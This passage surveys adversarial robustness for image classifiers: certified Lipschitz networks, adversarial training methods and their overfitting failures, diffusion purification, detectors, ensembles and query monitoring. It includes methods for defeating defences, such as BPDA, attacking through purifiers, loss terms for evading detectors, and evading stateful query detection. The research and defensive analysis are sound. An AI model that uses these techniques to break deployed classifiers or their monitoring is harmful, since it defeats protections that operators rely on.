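*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to 2 billion parameters. The table combines its best results with those of the networks trained for the VNN-COMP benchmark. All these guarantees are deterministic.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
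| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | l∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

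The l∞ figures may not be the highest, since De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, both report improvements over earlier certified training. For l2, the best Lipschitz network of 2025, BRONet, had certified 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at 36/255. The CIFAR results in the table, like BRONet's, used extra training images from a diffusion model, but LipNeXt's ImageNet results did not.

An l2 budget of 36/255 is far smaller than an l∞ budget of 8/255, despite the larger number. A change that uses the whole l∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 image is about 12 times too large for the l2 budget. On the harder l∞ test, requiring a proof lowers accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network correctly classifies 57% of unaltered images, while the best adversarially trained network keeps about 74% accuracy even under attack.

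### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate applies to whatever label the model gives, even a wrong one. A classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75 would be certified everywhere but useless.

An adversarial example can also be certified. If a clean image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it by 1.0, the altered image may end up 0.7 beyond the boundary, with a larger certified radius than the original. A large radius is therefore not a sign that an image is genuine.

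Defenders of certification can reply that the guarantee holds whether or not anyone notices that an image has been altered. If the model labels a clean image correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, it also correctly labels every altered version within that radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so the constant classifier would score 10% on ten equally common classes. The objection therefore rules out using certificates to detect altered images in live inputs, but not using certified accuracy to evaluate a model before release.

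Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows the radius can skip the region where no adversarial example exists. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible, but a white-box attacker can calculate the radius herself. Knowing the radius speeds up her search outside the guaranteed region, though there is still no adversarial example for her to find inside it.

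Their point about norms is harder to answer. For an image with n values, an l2 certificate of radius R guarantees safety against l∞ changes only up to R/√n. The radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example covers 2.9 colour steps on a CIFAR-10 image. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers 0.4 of a step, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Such guarantees usually don't cover rotations either. Attack-based tests are also limited to the changes they try, but a buyer is more likely to read general protection into something sold as a guarantee than into a test result.

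Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards, which would make certification "security theater". This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how users behave, and they call for research on it.

They also want certification code that outsiders can audit, and later work supports this. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable faults in the reference software for a well-known type of Lipschitz network. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for most of those images. One common cause of such faults is an algorithm that approaches L from below. If it stops early, its estimate of L is too small, which makes every certified radius too large.

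An assessor should therefore attack a certified model inside its certified radius as well as outside it. If the guarantee is deterministic, a single successful attack inside the radius proves that the certificate is wrong.

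## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right label despite the attacks. It lacks the guarantees of certified training but achieves higher measured robustness. *Nasty Adversarial Training*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, ranks it among the two most effective defences that have no mathematical proof of robustness. The other is robust distillation, in which a network learns to match a robust teacher.

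### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the designer solves the outer minimisation. Suppose one set of parameters gives an image a loss of 0.1, which an attack can raise to 3.0. Another set gives a loss of 0.4, which an attack can raise only to 0.9. For this image, the first set is better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under the adversarial one.

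Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD in 2017. A typical run on CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. **Draw a batch** of labelled images, for example 128.
2. **Attack it.** Run PGD against the current parameters, usually ten steps of 2/255 from a random start with a budget of 8/255.
3. **Compute the loss** on the altered images, using their original labels.
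4. **Update the parameters** against the gradient of that loss, treating the altered images as fixed.
5. **Repeat** with new batches and new attacks, for about 100 passes through the training set.
6. **Keep the version** that did best under attack on images set aside for this purpose.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, at the true worst case, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient with that change held constant. PGD only approximates the worst case, and a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks.

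In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) used nearly this recipe to train ResNet-18, a small image network. The trained network classified 85.04% of unaltered images correctly, and 44.28% under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, a network of this design classifies about 93% of unaltered images correctly and almost none under attack.

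### What the inner attack costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each. A ten-step attack therefore requires eleven forward-and-backward passes per update, compared with one in standard training.

The computation grows less than elevenfold, because the attack needs gradients only for the image and not for the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, and an attack step takes about two. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take 23, or 7.7 times as much computation as an ordinary update. With the TRADES loss, described below, the total is 27, or nine times as much.

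### TRADES and weight perturbation

A model can fail under attack because it gets an image wrong anyway, or because it gets the image right but an attack can flip the label. TRADES, published in 2019, gives each kind of failure its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used. Mądry and colleagues' loss would be 0.51, since it depends only on the altered image.

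A larger β generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The second term does not use the label, so a designer can also apply it to unlabelled images. A later variant, MART, puts more weight on images that the model already misclassifies.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced in 2020, perturbs the model's parameters as well as the image. Before each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the altered images, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes barely affect the loss, which tend to stay robust on new images. AWP adds one forward-and-backward pass to the eleven already required.

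RobustBench lists results for the three main methods on the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the standard width). Mądry and colleagues' PGD training has 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for TRADES and 56.17% and 85.36% for AWP. One task in *MLS-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems have to design a better training procedure, still includes all three among its baselines, along with MART.

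Newer additions to adversarial training need careful testing. Gonçalves and colleagues inserted a small module that rescales a network's internal features and trained it with extra loss terms. On ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. They designed the module to avoid gradient masking, but the difference suggests that some of the gain under PGD came from making that attack less effective.

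### One-step training and its collapse

Replacing the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step from a random start reduces the number of passes from eleven to two. An early version of this "fast" training, from 2020, reached 43.21% robust accuracy with a small network, close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues reached with a much larger one.

The drawback of training with a one-step attack is catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, often within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero. Accuracy under the one-step attack keeps rising, so the collapse does not show in the training loss.

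The collapse happens because the network can lower its training loss without becoming robust. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the original image, 3.0 after 4 colour steps and 0.1 after 8. FGSM moves all 8 steps at once and reaches a loss of 0.1, so the image appears safe during training, but PGD can find the peak at 4. Training has shaped the loss so that the one-step attack misses the peak, which is a form of gradient masking.

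A designer can catch the collapse by running a short PGD attack on held-out images after every pass through the training data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard during training. Without it, the paper's fast training method collapsed in half its runs. With it, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half a percentage point above two earlier fast methods. Four runs is a small sample, since a method that still collapsed half the time would get through all four about 6% of the time. Multi-step training remained more robust but took several times as much computation.

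### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting can develop during multi-step training, more slowly than catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes better at resisting attacks on the training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Designers normally reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, at set points in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images jumps after the first reduction, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and then falls as training continues. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting does not depend on a weak training attack, and the network loses only some of its robustness, rather than nearly all of it.

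The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, as in step 6 of the algorithm. The designer must find the peak on separate validation images, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the result.

Early stopping also changes how the variants compare. Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 paper on robust overfitting has a RobustBench entry with 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly more than TRADES. Its network is twice as wide as the TRADES network, so the comparison is imperfect, but part of the nine-point gap between TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' model may come from when training stopped rather than from the loss.

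Other remedies make it harder for the model to fit the training images too closely. One averages the model's parameters over many updates. Another replaces labels such as "100% cat" with softer ones that give other classes some probability. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) has a similar effect.

### Extra and generated images

Training on more images also reduces robust overfitting, because the network sees each image less often. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but these can be supplemented with photographs from other sources or with images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10.

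The table traces the CIFAR-10 record at an l∞ budget of 8/255, using the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each model.

| Year | Method or change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
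| 2020 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
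| 2024 | MeanSparse added to that network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |

Training on extra photographs raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by almost nine points. Generated images later produced a similar gain, and images from a better generator then added another 4.6 points with half as many images. The training settings also changed between the two papers that used generated images, so image quality may not account for all of that further improvement.

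AWP seems to help less when data are plentiful. Without extra images, the AWP entry is 3.1 points above TRADES. Among WideResNet-28-10 models trained with extra images, the AWP entry is only 0.5 points above a 2019 method that trained on unlabelled photographs (60.04% compared with 59.53%). One would expect this if AWP and extra data both reduce the same overfitting.

*VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, ranks the model in the last row as the most robust, with 75.28%. That model uses an operator from *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added after training. The operator removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average, on the theory that these variations are more useful to attackers than to the network. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' model under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

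But by flattening small variations, MeanSparse also flattens the gradient, much as rounding pixel values does. When evaluators bypassed this with Auto-PGD and BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network, where MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's 42.66%.

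Bartoldson and colleagues' network therefore still led the CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. No entry on that list is newer than 2024.

### How far scaling can go

To find out whether more data and larger networks could solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted a formula for the test loss to some of these runs, and it also predicted the loss accurately for two sets of generated images left out of the fit. With perfect generated images, it becomes

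loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. This attack leaves about one point more accuracy than AutoAttack.

With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the predicted loss is 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the accuracy is about 74%. Using ten times as many parameters and images takes 100 times as much computation and raises the accuracy to 81%. With an infinite network and infinite data, the loss falls to 0.48 and the accuracy levels off at 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

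The formula was more useful for deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation. It suggested that the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good, and that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which has 267 million parameters. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to run.

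Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the 10% of images that scaling cannot fix can be classified correctly. AutoAttack had produced 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. If people could label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

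Of the 2,629 images, 727 were judged invalid because too few of the four judges recognised the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The original label no longer applies to these images, although a perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to guarantee that it does. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

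The two estimates of 90% support each other less than it seems, because one extrapolates far beyond the tested range and the other comes from three people who all worked on the study. Still, the invalid images can be inspected directly, and they show that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, but Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary ones. For all 186 models on four RobustBench lists (which it calls tracks), it subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust model. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three choices of reference model.

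| Track | Models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The result depends on the reference model because each reference suits a different question. A company deciding what to deploy could use any ordinary model, so the best one is a reasonable comparison. But the best ordinary model often has a newer architecture than the robust ones, and that difference does not result from adversarial training. The same-architecture column comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method.

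One robust WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench list has 92.44% clean accuracy, 7.1 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model (99.5%). The gap to an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 3.6 points using the accuracy given in *VanillaBench* (96.0%), or 2.3 points using RobustBench's own figure (94.78%). The robust model was also trained on 20 million generated images, so none of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of adversarial training.

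About half the architecture comparisons use a stand-in because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact design. This distorts the CIFAR-100 average most. For the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, *VanillaBench* reports a gap of 20.2 points to its stand-in. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the stand-in's figure for CIFAR-10, whereas an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* seems to have used the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake. The ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match have an average gap of 14.0 points, which is probably the better estimate.

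Averages over a whole track also include old and unusual models. The largest CIFAR-10 gap, 54.8 points, is for a small network trained for certification. The ten most robust models average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, but still 13.1 points below on ImageNet.

Combining networks can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the 2023 model in the earlier table, its clean accuracy is about two points higher and its robust accuracy is one point lower.

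### Why robustness costs accuracy

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the loss of clean accuracy: the network has to give up useful but fragile features, it has too little data, or it is too small.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that fragile features can improve accuracy. In a small version of their example, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 900 weak features leans towards the correct label by 0.1 on average, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features leans towards the correct label by 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

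An attacker with a budget of 0.2 shifts each weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1 on average. The total becomes −90, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is too large to flip, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Adversarial training produces that classifier, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. More data or a larger network cannot recover this loss, because the weak features are informative but easy for the attacker to reverse.

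In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain fragile features that are useful for classification. They altered training images with a targeted attack, for instance so that a network labelled a dog as a cat, and then relabelled each image with the attack's target. Nearly every label now looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have carried information useful for recognising real cats. The experiment shows that fragile features exist and help, but it does not show how much accuracy a network must lose without them.

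Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust training needs more data. They analysed two overlapping clouds of points in n dimensions, where a single example can be enough to learn an accurate ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √n is about 55, but the theorem describes only the rate of growth, not the number of images needed.

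The record table supports this explanation. Between 2020 and 2023, extra data and better training raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 85.29% to 93.25% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 70.69%. If fragile features were the whole explanation, clean accuracy should not have risen so much alongside robustness.

The argument about size goes back to Mądry and colleagues. They found that a small network trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful, although it learned the ordinary task well. A boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that merely separates them. Three networks of different sizes, from the same 2021 paper and with the same 100 million generated images, show the effect on CIFAR-10:

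| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

The largest network had 7.6 points more robust accuracy than the smallest, but only 1.4 points more clean accuracy. Size matters for robustness, but it explains little of the loss in clean accuracy in this comparison.

Invalid images may add to the drawbacks of adversarial training. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that the attacks used in training also produce such images. If so, the network sometimes learns to label an image as a horse when it no longer shows one.

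The explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the shortage of data. Training on more images has removed some of the accuracy loss that looked inherent in 2019. No experiment has removed the shortage of data and the limits on model size at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss comes from fragile features.

### Attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used to generate its training examples. To measure robustness to other attacks, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. No model had trained on all nine types, which include changes bounded in the l1, l2 or l∞ norm, colour changes, small shifts of pixel positions, elastic distortions and changes made through JPEG compression.

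For each attack and strength, Dai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 specifically against it. A model's score is

100 × (the model's accuracy under the attack) / (the specialist's accuracy under the attack)

If the model has 30% accuracy under an attack and the specialist has 60%, the score is 50. A model trained against three norms with extra data had the highest average score over all 180 attacks, 67.76. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, even the model with that score classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under at least one attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

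The worst case is a severe test because each model is compared with 180 specialists and some attacks are stronger than any it trained on. Attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values were generally the hardest to resist. Under elastic distortions, the best model averaged only 38.48. Bending an image slightly can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so there is no reason to expect training within that limit to protect against it.

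Methods that improve robustness to one known attack did not reliably improve robustness to other attacks. Dai and colleagues trained further models against attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. Training with one million generated images raised the average score to 69.14 but left the worst-case score about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, possibly because the larger networks overfitted to the training attack. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Elastic distortions caused this decline, as the worst-case score rose for every other type of attack.

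## Purifying inputs, detecting attacks and monitoring queries

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, and the designer has to repeat it for every new model. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and instead clean each input before it reaches the model, reject suspicious inputs, combine the outputs of several models or runs, or detect the long series of similar queries that many black-box attacks need.

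### Compression and feature squeezing

The simplest cleaning methods remove some fine detail from an image before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. Examples include JPEG compression and replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbours. Feature squeezing, from 2017, applies the same idea to detection. It classifies an image before and after smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and rejects the image if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.

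These methods are weak against an attacker who knows about them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that averaging filters and JPEG barely change an ordinary image, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This method, BPDA, also defeats rounding.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification changes the image much more. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first mixes the input x with random noise:

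noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Before scaling, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8 colour steps is 0.063. With α = 0.9, that change shrinks to 0.060, and the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) found that robustness kept rising and clean accuracy kept falling as noise increased.

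In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject the argument for purification, which is that a diffusion model has learned to produce natural images, so its output should not contain an adversarial change. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole purification process can steer the model towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

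Kassis and colleagues attribute the high robustness figures in earlier papers on denoising defences partly to faulty gradients. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so evaluators recompute the steps during the backward pass. Kassis and colleagues found problems in all the earlier implementations of this method. In some, a rounding error could make the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. Many also averaged too few random runs, which left the gradient noisy.

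The scoring was also too lenient, because most evaluators purified the final altered image only once. Suppose the classifier gets an image wrong after 10% of its random purifications. A single trial will usually count that image as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned about such resubmissions in *DiffHammer*. A defender can respond by taking the majority label from ten purifications, which would almost never be wrong for this image but does not help when most purifications fail.

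The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The attacks used an l∞ budget of 8/255, except in the last row. GDMP is a variant that also uses the input to guide the denoising.

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, majority of ten purifications | 91.02% | 92.19% |
| One purification, earlier gradients | 62.11% | 24.53% |
| One purification, corrected gradients | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| Every one of ten purifications must be correct | 17.19% | 7.03% |
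| Majority of ten purifications | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.13% | 0.39% |

Each figure comes from only 256 images, so 39.45% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. The 17.19% figure is a harsh measure because the attack could run for 100 steps and counted as successful if any of the ten copies failed at any step, so some successes may have been due to chance. But the majority vote is a fair test of a defence that could be deployed, and under it DiffPure still scored far below the 74% of the best adversarially trained network.

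BPDA would have missed much of this weakness. With a majority vote, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy against it, because BPDA treats the purifier as if it did nothing, which is a poor approximation when the purifier changes even clean images.

The low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together. Independent noise mostly averages out over a patch, but a shift of the whole patch remains. The attack limits visible change with a learned similarity measure instead of a norm, so the 3.13% is not comparable with the rows above. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help; the attack still left only 0.78% accuracy.

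The newer MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but their attack had no useful gradient, because computing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote and 2.73% when all 128 copies had to be classified correctly.

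*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth the adversarial change into a consistent direction, so their name seems misleading. *TARO* (2026) confirmed that two standard purifiers have 0.0% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, and reported that its own purifier held up much better. Given the record of earlier purifiers, there is good reason to wait for outside evaluators to attack this one before relying on that result.

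### Detectors and false alarms

A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across an image and classify the image at each position. The score is the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the resulting probabilities. With two labels, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.08 bits, while 0.6 and 0.4 have 0.97 bits. Covering part of an adversarial image tends to make the classifier less certain than covering part of an ordinary one. On nine standard attacks, the detector's accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5%.

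The threshold determines how many attacks the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose five harmless images score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacks score 4, 5, 7 and 8. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector catches every attack but rejects one harmless image. If the threshold is raised to 6.5, the detector accepts all the harmless images but misses two attacks.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the false-alarm rate.

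| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Some research on detectors has used a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Such a detector may look good on a test set in which half the images are adversarial, but in deployment its false alarms would overwhelm anyone who had to review them. It could still be useful if an alarm only triggers a simple response, such as asking the user for another photograph.

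A detector can itself be attacked, because it is a second classifier with the labels "harmless" and "adversarial". If D is its score and τ its threshold, the attacker looks for an image x′ that minimises

max(z_y − max z_k, 0) + λ · max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's loss from their original attack, and λ sets the weight on evading the detector. When both terms reach zero, the model is on the verge of misclassifying an image that the detector accepts. Having to evade the detector as well makes the attack harder, but often doesn't prevent it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. The sliding-square detector relies on adversarial images lying close to the decision boundary, so an attacker might evade it by pushing the image further across.

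### Ensembles and randomisation

An ensemble passes the same input to several models and returns the majority label. This makes it harder to attack if the models have different weaknesses. Suppose three linear classifiers each have 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and give an image a score of 3. An attacker needs a change of 7.65 colour steps per pixel to fool one classifier, but must fool two to change the majority label. If two classifiers agree on the signs of only half their weights, fooling both with the same change takes 15.3 steps. If they agree on 90%, it takes 8.5.

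Models trained for the same task usually resemble each other, which is why adversarial examples transfer between them. Training the models to differ has not reliably solved this problem, and the defence that fell from 48.4% to 0% used this approach. An ensemble can also make a weak attack fail just because its combined gradient is awkward to compute, but this protection disappears when the attacker uses a suitable loss.

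Randomisation changes the input or the network slightly on each run. This often only hides the gradient, which a white-box attacker can estimate by averaging over many runs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices. The purifiers were then largely unable to remove adversarial changes, so most of their apparent robustness had come from randomness.

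Adding noise to a model can force a black-box attacker to make more queries. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that the effect depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the changes the attacker uses to probe the model. Suppose two of the attacker's queries should differ in loss by 0.004, but the defender's noise gives each loss a random error of 0.02. The error in the difference is then 0.028, seven times the difference itself, and the attacker must average about 50 repetitions to bring the error down to 0.004. Probes ten times as large would raise the difference to 0.04, which exceeds the error without repetition, but they would give a cruder estimate of the gradient.

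### Recognising an attack from its queries

A black-box attacker may send thousands of nearly identical images while searching for an adversarial example. A detector that examines one input at a time misses this pattern, but a company can look for it in its query history. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, convert each query into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. They compare each query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account, and cancel the account if the average distance is too small. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

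Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. The attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

Blacklight, a system by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), compares queries across all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that 112 and 118 may become the same number. It then applies a one-way hash function to short stretches of the rounded image, turning each into a code that is hard to reverse. Up to 50 of these codes form the image's fingerprint. A small change to an image leaves most rounded values the same, so similar images share many codes. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint matches an earlier one too closely. In the original tests, it detected most attacks after two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it flagged.

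Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) realised in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that each rejection gives the attacker information. Their method first finds the smallest size of random change that Blacklight usually accepts. It then runs an ordinary black-box attack with changes of that size, and replaces any rejected query with another random one.

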